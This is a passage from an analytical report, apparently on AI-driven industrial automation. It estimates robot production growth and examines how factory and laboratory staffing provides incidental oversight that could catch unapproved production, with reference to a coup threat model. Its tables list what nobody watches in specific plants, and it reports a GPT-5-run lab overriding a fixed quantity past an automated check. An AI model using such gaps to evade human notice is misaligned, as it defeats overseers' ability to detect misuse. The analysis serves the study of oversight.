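| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years | no final projection |
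| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Counts of humanoids differ. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports a figure from the market research firm Interact Analysis of more than 20,000 for 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before. The counts may differ because firms define humanoids differently, and the difference hardly affects a forecast in the millions. It matters more that only about 10% of the robots went into real-world use, mostly small trials, while the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. Denain and Rivière themselves consider the six-month doubling time anomalous, because growth started from such a small number and most buyers don't expect the robots to do useful work.

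Wartime production is one guide to how far a surge in demand could speed up robot production. US output of fighter planes multiplied by 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by 2.8 a year during it, an acceleration factor of about 2.2. For Soviet tanks the factor was about 1.4. Output of wheeled robots now multiplies by about 1.2 a year. Applying the lower factor raises that to 1.7 a year, a doubling time of just under 16 months. For four-legged robots, the range of factors gives doubling times of five to eight months.

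The comparison is loose. Governments at war could order car makers to build tanks, which no robot company can do, but demand for a machine that replaces manual workers could be larger than any army's demand. The comparison also depends on which cases are chosen. The small first-person-view drones used in the war in Ukraine are probably the closest of these products to a robot, and world production of them accelerated by a factor of only about 1.2. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to growing by a factor of 4.65 a year, but still took four years to become an industry.

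The first delay is building the factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after groundbreaking, and Denain and Rivière assume six to nine months as the best case for China. New plants in most Western countries take two years or more, although Ford converted an existing plant in Kentucky to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

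Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots the current supply of parts could support by dividing the world's yearly production of each component by the number one robot needs. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The tightest limit comes from precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid needs six, which allows 500,000 humanoids. It makes about two million cycloidal reducers and each humanoid needs four, which gives the same limit. Torque sensors would allow 1.25 million humanoids and servo motors about 4.5 million.

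The ceiling of 500,000 is about thirty times output in 2025, and it is generous because it assumes that no other industry gets any reducers and that the robots have simple hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and robots like that could need three times as many reducers or more. But reducers don't require the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese firms are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière think a fourfold increase by 2030 is a reasonable minimum and that strong demand could lead to a ten- to thirtyfold increase.

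The projections for 2030 all depend on the leap in ability. Without one, the expected numbers are much lower. Wang expects large-scale commercial use of humanoids only after 2032 and a little over 700,000 shipped for real-world work by 2035, less than half of Denain and Rivière's low figure for 2030.

### How many people would be there

Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They assume the plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers to operate. The low figure is based on battery plants, which employ about as many people as it took to build them, and the high figure is based on car plants, which employ two to three times as many people as it took to build them.

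That is 2,000 to 6,000 people per plant. Even with four crews covering nights and weekends, 500 to 1,500 people would be on site at any time, at least as many as the larger workforce in the invented example. These plants would not be lights-out, so a rapid build-up of humanoids on these assumptions would keep a great deal of incidental oversight. Many more people would work for the suppliers.

The number could easily be wrong, however. One American humanoid factory plans for 500 staff in 70,000 square feet, and at that density the twenty plants would need nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière note this higher figure but set it aside because larger plants use labour more efficiently. The number could also be too high, since capable humanoids would be obvious candidates for jobs in a humanoid factory. The staffing range is based on how firms make cars and batteries today, and they may make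 robots differently.

Even a large workforce might have nothing improper to report, as in Forethought's coup example. Robots with dangerous software would look normal as they left the line.

### Comparing the estimates

Denain and Rivière expect current trends to bring humanoid production to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Production would then have to double every nine to twelve months to reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, or every six to eight months to reach 5 to 10 million. The studies at first seem to disagree in a surprising way, because factories run by people would double their output at least as fast as Davidson and Hadshar's robots would double in number without people.

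This is because humanoids are a tiny industry inside a huge economy. Their makers can buy existing steel, motors and electricity, and hire workers from car plants. In Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, the robots also have to reproduce the factories, and in Binder's they have to reproduce the mines and power stations too. A small industry can double very quickly until it has used up what the rest of the economy can supply, and the estimates of self-replication describe what happens after that. The two kinds of estimate therefore don't confirm each other, even where the doubling times are similar.

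*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes robot production that depends on people from self-replication, using a ratio that measures how far robots sustain their own numbers. When the ratio is close to zero, robots exist only because human-run industry keeps making them, the case Denain and Rivière study. Between zero and one, robots help to make robots and may matter a great deal to the economy, but their numbers still depend on people. Self-replication begins only above one. Even then, shortages or other limits may stop the growth, though Davidson and Hadshar think this less likely. The middle range could last a long time, and people would still be needed somewhere in the process, even if few worked on any one factory floor.

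Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that the common picture of factories full of humanoids making humanoids is unrealistic, because mass production already relies on simpler machines. In his example, a product requires 1,000 motions. A firm could have 1,000 general-purpose robots each make the whole product, or it could pass the product along a chain of 1,000 devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. The cost and speed figures are illustrative, but most factories already divide work this way.

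Drexler sees designing all those devices as the main obstacle. He expects AI to overcome it by designing specialised machines that existing machine tools and 3D printers can make. He thinks better design matters far more than better robots, which would do the remaining jobs that require improvisation.

Part of his case is out of date. He cites a robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, while Binder notes that the Chinese firm Unitree now sells a whole child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. The main argument holds up better, and the other writers largely accept it. Davidson and Hadshar expect humanoids to be useful at first, because most equipment suits human bodies, but later to be replaced by other designs. Binder deliberately chose humanoids for his calculation as an expensive way to replace workers.

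If Drexler is right, a factory could automate most of its work with machines that nobody would call robots. The number of humanoids would then be a poor measure of how close an industrial explosion is, and a shortage of reducers would do little to prevent one. Such a factory would also be harder to misuse in one respect, because a chain of 1,000 single-motion devices can make little except the product it was built for, whereas a humanoid can switch products as soon as it gets new software. To make something its owners hadn't approved, the factory would need new machinery, which people would currently have to order, deliver and install. Drexler expects AI to take over much of that work too.

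## How working automated plants are staffed and watched

Drexler's chain of simple machines would still need people to install it. In the plants that newspapers call dark factories, people currently do much more than that. Most of what outsiders know about staffing at these plants comes from the owners, and the reporters who get inside usually go as the company's guests. This evidence is thin and probably understates the number of workers, because a company that wants to look advanced has more reason to leave workers out than to exaggerate their number.

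### FANUC and the month without supervision

FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots and controls for machine tools, has been automating its own factories for more than thirty years. The best-known claim about lights-out manufacturing concerns its compound at Oshino, Japan. *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year*, a New Atlas article, reports that by 2003 robots there were building about 50 other robots a day and running unsupervised for up to a month. The figure comes from a CNN Money article of that year. A FANUC vice president said at the time that the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

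FANUC now describes its plants more modestly. In *Introduction of Factories*, a guide to its plants on its website, FANUC claims long unmanned running only for the factories that machine parts, where robot cells can work through nights and weekends. If the last shift leaves at six on Friday evening and the next arrives at eight on Monday morning, that is 62 hours, far less than a month. In the robot factory, finished robots travel automatically to a test area and run there continuously before being inspected and shipped. FANUC doesn't say there how much of the assembly work people do.

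In other FANUC buildings, workers assemble spindles alongside collaborative robots, which can safely share a space with people. Workers and robots also lift and fit heavy parts together in the factories that make moulding and cutting machines. By contrast, robots do everything in the factory for servo amplifiers, the units that power a robot's motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. FANUC's first attempt at full automation was a building that opened in 2000 to make cabinets for robot controllers. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* explains that robots there cut, bend, weld and paint the sheet metal. The month-long figure may have been right for one line in 2003, but it is a poor guide to the whole compound.

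*More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a trade magazine editor's tour of one of the Oshino factories with a busload of visitors, when the compound had 20 factories and more than 2,700 robots. The hall was as big as an arena and full of untended machines. The visitors saw only one worker, far down a row with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment, and they all turned to stare at him. His job was the kind that produces incidental oversight, because it took him past many machines for a reason unrelated to what they were making. But he could be near only a small part of the hall at once. The staffing may also not have been typical, because FANUC was expecting more than 4,000 customers at its open house that week and had good reason to show them an empty floor.

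Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC's European business, described a similar setup in an interview for Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021). He said some factories run with only a handful of people working in them. Most of the staff are engineers "behind the scenes", who get an automatic alarm on their phones when something goes wrong. FANUC therefore has plenty of skilled people to deal with a fault once a sensor has found it, but they have little chance of finding a fault that no sensor covers.

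The sensors detect some things that a worker would once have noticed. In the machining factories, FANUC tracks whether each machine is running and whether its accuracy is drifting. It also measures humidity, light and the mist of cutting fluid in the air.

FANUC opened a newer plant for motor parts in June 2024 to replace two older ones. According to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, machines there handle the whole process from the supply of material to shipping. They also change the jaws that grip each part in the lathe and top up the cutting fluid, jobs that would otherwise bring a person to the machine. Yet FANUC also improved the ventilation and placed mist-producing equipment under the exhaust system, so that the air would be as safe as in an ordinary assembly factory. This suggests that FANUC expected people to spend time in the building.

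### What robots do in the humanoid factories

UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production at a new factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots"* (2026). The "robots building robots" slogan is the company's own. According to Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026), UBTech announced the plant on the messaging service WeChat, so press coverage rests largely on what the company chose to publish.

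曹 (2026) gives the most detailed list of tasks in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, an article for the Chinese state-run site China.org.cn. UBTech's humanoids unload and stack pallets, load materials and carry them around the plant. TechRadar's *China's UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* also describes the humanoids unloading materials. The final assembly area uses different equipment: collaborative robots, driverless carts, power-assisted manipulators and work tables that rotate 360 degrees.

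That equipment suggests that people still do part of the assembly. A power-assisted manipulator is usually a lifting arm that takes the weight of a part while a person guides it into place, and a turning table lets whoever is fitting the part reach it from any side. Kanchwala writes that robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage, which is consistent with this. The humanoids bring the parts, and other machines and probably people put them together. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests and a surface check in a lighting tunnel before an automated store takes it in.

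The production figures also suggest that the plant is staffed. UBTech says the line finishes a robot every ten minutes and can make 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour days, which looks like the work of a single shift. A line that ran day and night all year would make more than 52,000. A shortage of parts or orders could also explain the gap.

It is unclear how many people work at Liuzhou. Its building covers 14,000 square metres, which would hold anywhere from about 55 to 1,100 people at the staffing densities Denain and Rivière considered for humanoid factories.

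Incidental oversight depends more on which tasks people still do than on how many people remain. A factory could keep many of its workers and still lose the ones who moved around. In the hypothetical plant that machines pump housings, the forklift driver smelled the hot insulation and the storeman wondered about the solvent. UBTech's humanoids do both kinds of work. Anyone who remains at an assembly table sees one stage of one product for most of the day, and doesn't see what arrives at the loading dock.

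According to Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026), the Chinese car maker XPENG has begun automated production of its IRON humanoid in the world's first factory where robots build robots. UBTech had called its own plant a world first a month earlier, and FANUC's robots were building robots more than twenty years before either. It is unclear which steps XPENG's robots perform and which are left to workers. Judging by Liuzhou, the robots are more likely to carry parts than to fit joints and wiring, but this is a guess.

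### Xiaomi's phone factory

The phone factory that Xiaomi opened in the Changping district of Beijing in July 2024 shows how inaccurate descriptions of a plant can become. Lei Jun, the company's founder, said that "100% of the key processes" were automated. New Atlas described a factory with no humans working on its production lines, although the same article mentions a few people in gowns and caps in a "war room". BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* later claimed that there were no human workers on site at all.

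Two reporters who went inside in early 2026, however, found people at work. Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* for Euronews, describes bright, white assembly halls and about 220 workers on a 310-metre line, who carry out inspections and step in when something looks wrong. Schmidt, in *Factory visit at Xiaomi* for the technology site Notebookcheck, also reports about 220 workers. He writes that software raises an alarm when a reading deviates and that technicians respond at once. People also do some of the most delicate work, such as cleaning camera lenses under a microscope.

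The figure of 220 staff almost certainly came from Xiaomi, since neither reporter is likely to have counted them. Schmidt went at the company's invitation, could not take photographs, and toured a line about 100 metres long, a third of the length that the figure refers to. But Xiaomi has no obvious motive to exaggerate its staffing, so the figure is good evidence against the claim that the factory is empty. Xiaomi now puts automation at 81% overall, and Lei's figure of 100% covered only the processes he considered key.

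Schmidt also gives figures for a conventional phone line, which allow a comparison.

| | Conventional line | Xiaomi's line |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 450 | 220 |
| Length | 600 m | 310 m |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Employees per phone per hour | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Employees per metre | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Making 600 phones an hour used to take 900 people on two conventional lines and now takes 220 on one, so the labour behind each phone has fallen by about three quarters. The new line is half as long as a conventional one, so a worker on it still has about as many colleagues within earshot. If each worker has a 0.2% chance per month of reporting a given problem, as assumed in the invented example, the chance that somebody reports it in a month falls from 83% with 900 people to 36% with 220, which is still far higher than the 2% for nine people. New Atlas reports that the factory has eleven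 lines, so if Xiaomi staffed them all alike, about 2,400 people would work there.

As in Liuzhou, machines now move the components, and Zhakiyanova saw automated carts carrying them along tracks. Xiaomi can also convert a line to a new phone model in ten hours, which used to take a week. Drexler's chain of single-purpose machines would be hard to convert to another product. A line built from interchangeable modules is easier to convert, but switching between phone models is a much smaller change than switching from phones to something the owners never approved.

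More recently, software has begun to replace the engineers' time at the machines. *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее* (Jin, 2026) reports Lei's account of a system called iBrain. When the line fits a phone's back panel, the gap on each side must be no more than 0.05 millimetres. Engineers used to spend about four hours adjusting the settings by hand. The software now analyses the process and proposes settings within two minutes, and finding and fixing a fault on the line takes three minutes instead of two hours. It is unclear whether an engineer approves each proposal. These are the company's best cases, and no outsider has measured them. If they are typical, engineers have lost most of the hours they spent beside a machine working out what was wrong with it, which is when they were most likely to notice something else.

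A group from Tsinghua University (2025) that toured the factory had a similar impression, that automated maintenance reduces "manual oversight". SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* adds that Xiaomi's software handles scheduling, camera inspection, defect detection and maintenance alerts, and that people remain because robots can't yet do the supervision and maintenance.

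### Empty floors at night

Machine shops come closer to the popular image of lights-out manufacturing, but mostly at night. When Xinhua reporters visited the Shenyang Machine Tool plant at ten at night, they saw hardly anyone. An inspector sits in a side room. In their account, *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), carried by 人民網, the Japanese-language site of People's Daily, a section head recalls that one person could once look after one or two machines at most and had to load and unload them by hand. The workshop has more than ten large machines, so a shift would then have needed more than five people on the floor. Driverless carts now bring the parts, and robot arms clamp them in place.

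The plant can run continuously for 24 hours, but the article doesn't say that it stays empty for that long. Software checks camera images for people smoking, which suggests that people sometimes enter the workshop.

Okuma, a Japanese machine-tool maker, divides its work between day and night. According to Seisanzai Japan, a trade magazine, operators make parts in small batches during the day and robots machine medium-sized batches at night. This keeps the jobs that need judgement on the day shift and leaves repeatable work to the robots. For a harm that builds up over months, such as unapproved production, the wait until morning hardly matters as long as the returning operators can see what the machines did overnight. They can't see it if a robot has already packed the parts and a cart has taken them away.

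### Plants run from a distance

Staff at Guanbaoshan Mining, part of the steel group Ansteel, run an ore-processing plant from an operations centre two kilometres away. They control the entire process from raw material to product. The plant has two large ball mills, rotating drums that crush ore, and uses robots for inspection and cleaning, according to 人民網. It is unclear how many people work in the operations centre or how often anyone visits the mills.

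The cleaning robots at Guanbaoshan matter a great deal for incidental oversight. Inspection robots replace part of an inspector's round because engineers have given them things to look for, but cleaning robots replace only the sweeping. A human cleaner might find a strange part in a bin. A cleaning robot could detect it only if somebody had fitted the robot with a camera and decided in advance what counts as strange.

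Industrial gas companies have run plants this way for decades. The operator in The Wall Street Journal's account stayed at home and went to the plant only when there was a fault. Gas production suits this arrangement because air comes in, oxygen or nitrogen leaves through a pipe, and nobody needs to load or unload anything. Oil companies also design small offshore platforms to run without a resident crew. Operators control the wells from a larger platform or from the shore, and technicians come by boat or helicopter for maintenance.

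These are probably the emptiest plants in regular use, and their long record shows that companies can run some kinds of production for long periods with nobody there. It doesn't show that they can do the same with a factory that makes robots. A gas plant makes one product from one material and couldn't make much else, so its owners lose little by having nobody around to notice an unexpected product. They still lose the chance that a passer-by will smell or hear a fault.

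### Chip plants

Chip plants are harder to classify, because they combine empty-looking floors with very large staffs. SlashGear lists Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, among the firms with heavily automated production. In a modern plant, carriers on overhead rails move silicon wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and the people on the floor mostly maintain and repair equipment. But these plants also depend on the unwritten knowledge of thousands of engineers, as Lee pointed out in his debate with Cotra.

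Those engineers would probably notice a machine behaving oddly, and they know enough to see why. They would be much less likely to notice a plant making the wrong chip, because the wafers travel in closed boxes and nobody can tell what a chip will do by looking at it. Incidental oversight of the product was weak in chip making long before automation, so a chip maker that removed everyone from its factory floor would lose less of it than a factory making pump housings would.

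ASE, another Taiwanese company, packages and tests finished chips and says it has 56 lights-out factories. That is far more than the few plants reporters have visited, and the number presumably depends on what ASE counts as a factory.

### How common unattended running is

It is hard to tell from such counts how common lights-out production is. The largest official figures come from China, which has built more than 56,000 basic-level smart factories, more than 9,000 advanced ones, more than 500 at a level called excellent, and 15 flagships, according to 人民網. More than 30% of Chinese manufacturers above a certain size have adopted AI. The grades describe how advanced a factory's technology is, not how many hours it runs with nobody inside, and the two can be very different, as Xiaomi's crowded line shows.

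Inbound Logistics' *Shining a Light on Dark Factories*, a trade column, says that very few of these plants are entirely free of workers and that many have skilled people overseeing each shift. It names Philips among the companies that run lights-out or nearly so. At Philips's razor factory in the Netherlands, 128 robots did the assembly, and nine people checked quality at the end of the process. The invented example also has nine workers, but the nine at Philips had the finished razors in front of them all day. They would have been well placed to notice a strange product, but not a leak at the other end of the building.

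Lights-out plants are rare partly because they are expensive. Singh writes that unattended running requires duplicate sensors, automatic inspection, a way to clear metal chips and coolant, and slow work to connect machines that different suppliers built in different decades. A firm with steady demand for the same part can earn that money back, but a shop with short production runs rarely does. IBM had a similar problem with a lights-out plant that made computer parts and keyboards, which it shut because, according to Inbound Logistics, the tooling was too inflexible. The same problem may keep people in many ordinary factories for a long time, whatever happens at the largest ones.

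The best evidence on monitoring comes from interviews with maintenance staff, summarised by Singh. Many of their projects to predict faults with live computer models are still pilots or cover one narrow task, such as flagging odd readings, and large installations are rare. The claim that many digital twins are really dashboards comes from the same interviews, but Singh gives no figure for the share of factories whose software can only report.

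This weakness has a useful side effect. Because the software can't control the equipment, a technician has to be in the building at night and might notice other things too. When a firm gives the software control, the technician no longer has a reason to be there, and the firm would see only the saving, not the loss of what the technician might have noticed.

Most of the monitoring in these plants also serves production. FANUC tracks its machines to keep them running for more of the day and to reduce defects. Okuma tracks progress by the minute to find bottlenecks, and large screens at Xiaomi show output, yield and efficiency. The software at Shenyang covers fires, smoking and energy use. All of this would help someone find a slow machine or a bad batch, but it isn't meant to reveal that a plant is making good parts for the wrong purpose. Such a plant would look healthy on screens like Xiaomi's.

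According to Inbound Logistics, inspection cameras can't work in the dark, so a dark factory has special lamps that light the object in front of the camera. The rest of the hall doesn't need lighting because no one has to see it.

The last column of the table below is an inference from how each plant is staffed and what its owner measures.

| Plant | Main evidence | People on site | People elsewhere | What probably nobody watches |
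|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, machining | Company | None on some nights and weekends | Engineers who get alarms by phone | Smells, noises and odd parts until staff return |
| FANUC, robot assembly | Company; one editor's visit to an Oshino factory | A handful in some plants | Engineers who get alarms by phone | Most of the floor, most of the time |
| Xiaomi, Changping | Two reporters on company tours | About 220 per line | None known | Little on the line itself, though few people see more than their own stage |
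| Shenyang Machine Tool, at night | State news agency | An inspector in a side room | None known | Anything on the floor that cameras and readings don't cover |
| Okuma, at night | Trade magazine | Operators by day, robots by night | Unclear | Parts that leave before morning |
| Guanbaoshan ore plant | State news agency | Unclear; robots clean and inspect | Operators two kilometres away | Whatever the inspection robots were not built to find |
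| Industrial gas plants | Newspaper, 2002 | None between call-outs | One operator for several plants | Everything without a sensor |
| Leading chip plants | General press | Many, mostly on maintenance | Unclear | What the chips are for |
| UBTech, Liuzhou | Company | Unclear; probably some on assembly | Unclear | Possibly deliveries and stores, where robots do the carrying |
| XPENG | Trade site's headline claim | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

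## Trials in which AI runs robots and laboratories

Most robots in those plants repeat motions that an engineer programmed. Replacing the people who remain would take AI that can cope with variation, such as parts jumbled in a bin, a cable that sags or a puzzling test result. Several companies have tried such AI on production lines and in laboratories since 2025. Most of the figures on these trials come from the companies that sell the robots or the AI.

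### Humanoids on production lines

In 2025, two humanoid robots loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding machine at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). The fullest account is *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, by Figure AI, the American company that built the robots. The trial lasted eleven months. The robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

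Figure AI measured its robots against three requirements. Each cycle could take no more than 84 seconds, the robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and nobody should have to pause or reset it during a shift. The company published these targets but not the results.

The totals allow a rough check on speed. The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or 240 per shift. An 84-second cycle would allow nearly 430. The robots may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, so the gap doesn't prove that they were slow. Even at 99% accuracy, they would have misplaced parts two or three times a shift, and either the robot or a person would have had to correct them.

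BMW is now testing the next model, Figure 03, in logistics. As Torka describes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the robot takes unsorted parts out of large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly workers need them. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reports that BMW's logistics head told The New York Times in August 2026 that the robots are "still slower than humans". He gave no figure. This job matters more for incidental oversight than the welding job did, because a person unpacking mixed containers handles many kinds of part and could notice one that doesn't belong.

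Other firms have longer records but publish less about them. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) estimates that Agility Robotics, another American maker, has about 75 humanoids in service. They have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites, over fifty times the running time at BMW. The survey advises buyers to ask how many hours a robot works between unplanned interventions, a number it says no company likes to volunteer. Industrial use is still rare. It accounted for only about 9% of the humanoids sold in 2025 by Unitree, the largest maker by volume, which is close to Wang's figure of 10% for the whole industry.

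The most ambitious plan is for up to 1,000 humanoids at the parts maker Schaeffler. Arnaud Robert, president of the supplier Hexagon Robotics, told Koetsier (2026) in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* that a fleet of that size would work across several factories. The company's two main measures are cycle time and human intervention. Robert doesn't expect lights-out plants, and wants robots that can switch between moving parts, inspecting them and scanning the building. Such a fleet could cover much of the ground that a forklift driver used to cover, with cameras running, but it would report only what its software could recognise as a problem.

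### What robots can do on their own

In *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), Rivière and Denain, who also produced Epoch AI's production estimates, rated robots' ability at 14 tasks on a scale from early research to commercial use. They counted only robots that see, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots. The table gives the tasks closest to factory work.

| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Best reported success | Speed | Human help and other limits |
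|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% | Close to human | Amazon's robot calls a person when it can't handle an item |
| Sorting packages | Works in the lab | About 95% over one hour | Four times slower | No test on other types or sizes of package |
| Folding laundry | Works in the lab | 99.4% over 24 hours, napkins only | 60% of human speed | No help during that run |
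| Connecting cables inside a computer | Severe limits in the lab | 100% for four rigid connectors; 99% claimed for flexible cables on battery packs | 27 seconds per rigid connector; human speed claimed for battery packs | No robot has tried the whole task |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Severe limits in the lab | 83% for threading shoelaces; about 52% across another firm's set of difficult tasks, including keys | Three to five times slower | No test on unfamiliar objects |
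| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Fragments only | Not given | A person did all the screwing |

Robots that only have to move around do better than robots that have to handle objects. They already deliver food and inspect underwater pipes, because being ten centimetres off course rarely matters. Robots that handle objects work commercially where a firm can design the surroundings to suit them. Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without much retraining.

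They worry less about speed, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But they estimate that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and the longer day makes up for a gap of at most 2.5 times when compared with an eight-hour shift. A robot that is four times slower than a person does five hours' worth of human work in a day.

Emptying bins was also hard for robots. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had taken a bag out of an indoor bin or closed it. One firm's cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but people had to operate them remotely in many unusual cases. In the hypothetical pump-housing plant, where a cleaner found a strange part in a bin, a person would probably still empty the bins for now. A remote operator might also see the part, but only if the robot happened to get stuck at that bin.

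General-purpose language models are much worse at moving robots directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had several models steer a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. None could make a simulated humanoid stand up, even though the simulation paused while they decided what to do.

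The language models did better when they supervised a separate controller that was already trained to move the robot. With older models, the pair did much worse than the controller alone. The strongest models closed most of that gap and helped with tasks that the controller couldn't do by itself. An AI that runs a factory would therefore probably leave the movements to other software or to ordinary machines.

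### A laboratory directed by a language model

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a trial in which the company connected its GPT-5 model to a cloud laboratory (an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely) run by the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 chose which mixtures to test for making a protein, machines prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, about 40% less than the best published result of $698.

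The laboratory still needed a lot of human work. Smith, Wong and colleagues list who did each job in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines. Eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, five helped with software while the experiments ran, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. When GPT-5 noted that repeat measurements disagreed, staff changed some of the supplies and checked them by hand. Staff also improved two of the main ingredients themselves. The 40% figure comes from tests that people carried out by hand in small tubes.

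The model did choose the experiments, though, and a program checked whether each design followed the rules on layout, quantities and available stock. The team then picked among the designs that passed. For the first three rounds, another language model playing a senior scientist criticised the designs. For the next two, the team picked at random. In the last round, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that human experts had written. Smith and colleagues do not mention anyone reading each order before the machines ran it.

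Two of the 480 trays of mixtures had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed quantity to make room for more of other ingredients. In the other, an arithmetic mistake left only two ingredients in every mixture. The program passed both designs, and the team discovered the errors only after the machines had run the trays. Someone filling the second tray by hand would probably have wondered why most of the bottles were still full. After seeing the first error, the team added a rule to block it.

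One scientist could have skimmed all the orders, since 480 trays over six months is fewer than three a day. The team presumably left out this check because errors did little harm, which seems fair for a harmless protein.

People still controlled the supplies. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients, but it could use only those that staff had bought and loaded. Like the storeman who couldn't find an order for the solvent, whoever bought them could have questioned an odd request. A laboratory that let its software buy supplies would lose that check.

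### Who screens a request

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) pointed out that the operator of a cloud laboratory doesn't necessarily know what it is running, whereas a customer who hires an ordinary contract laboratory must say what experiments they want. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, warn that somebody developing a chemical or biological weapon could use a cloud laboratory to hide the work or to get equipment they lacked. They think it would usually help with only some of the steps, but that current screening might not deter a customer who could conceal their identity and purpose.

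*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the danger is small for now. RAND, an American research institute, counted 15 cloud-laboratory organisations in 2025, but according to the post, most serve only their owners and only a handful accept outside customers. Before running a new customer's experiment, the provider's staff ask what it is for and help adapt it to their machines, which takes time. One provider's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year.

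These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the conversation comes at the start and most orders come later. At Ginkgo, people decided in advance what kinds of experiment GPT-5 could request, and the program then accepted any request of those kinds. This arrangement is good at blocking orders outside the agreed range. It would do little about a customer who lied at the start, or whose purpose changed later, because the program checked whether the machines could carry out an order but did not check its purpose.

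According to the forum post, ordinary contract laboratories are a greater concern than cloud laboratories for some dangerous work, even though people do the work there, because they suit small custom jobs better. This isn't evidence that technicians fail to notice things, but it is a reminder that having a technician doesn't guarantee safety. The post recommends that cloud laboratories screen both materials and instructions, check who their customers are, and agree on common standards so that a customer whom one provider rejects can't go to another.

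Technicians in a cloud laboratory may not be able to make up for weak screening. The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* notes that even highly automated laboratories have staff, but at one Californian company The Guardian found conveyor belts carrying the samples and robot arms loading them. Someone walking past might see a spill but could tell very little about an experiment from a tray of clear liquid, much as a worker in a chip plant can't tell what a chip is for.

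### The dispute over hands and repairs

Sceptics such as Lee think robots' physical limitations will keep people in factories for a long time. In his newsletter, Understanding AI (2026), he cites 15 household-style tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025, most of which would be trivial for an eight-year-old. The firm Physical Intelligence completed ten of them within four months, which impressed Holson, but its robots succeeded only 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all of them.

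One of the most common humanoid robots can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down. At Agility, a few robots that had been in use for some time began to fall when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up. Engineers eventually found that thousands of steps had bent a circuit board in the leg, so crouching pulled a cable loose. Understanding AI also reports that a robot's price has usually been well under half the cost of putting it to work.

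Cotra favours the reply that control software is the larger limit. Humanoids can do things under remote human control that they can't do under their own software. Tesla's robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently controlled by human operators. Touch may also matter less than Lee thinks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras and more demonstrations. Transfer to new tasks is also improving quickly. In August 2026 the firm Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and another firm soon announced something similar.

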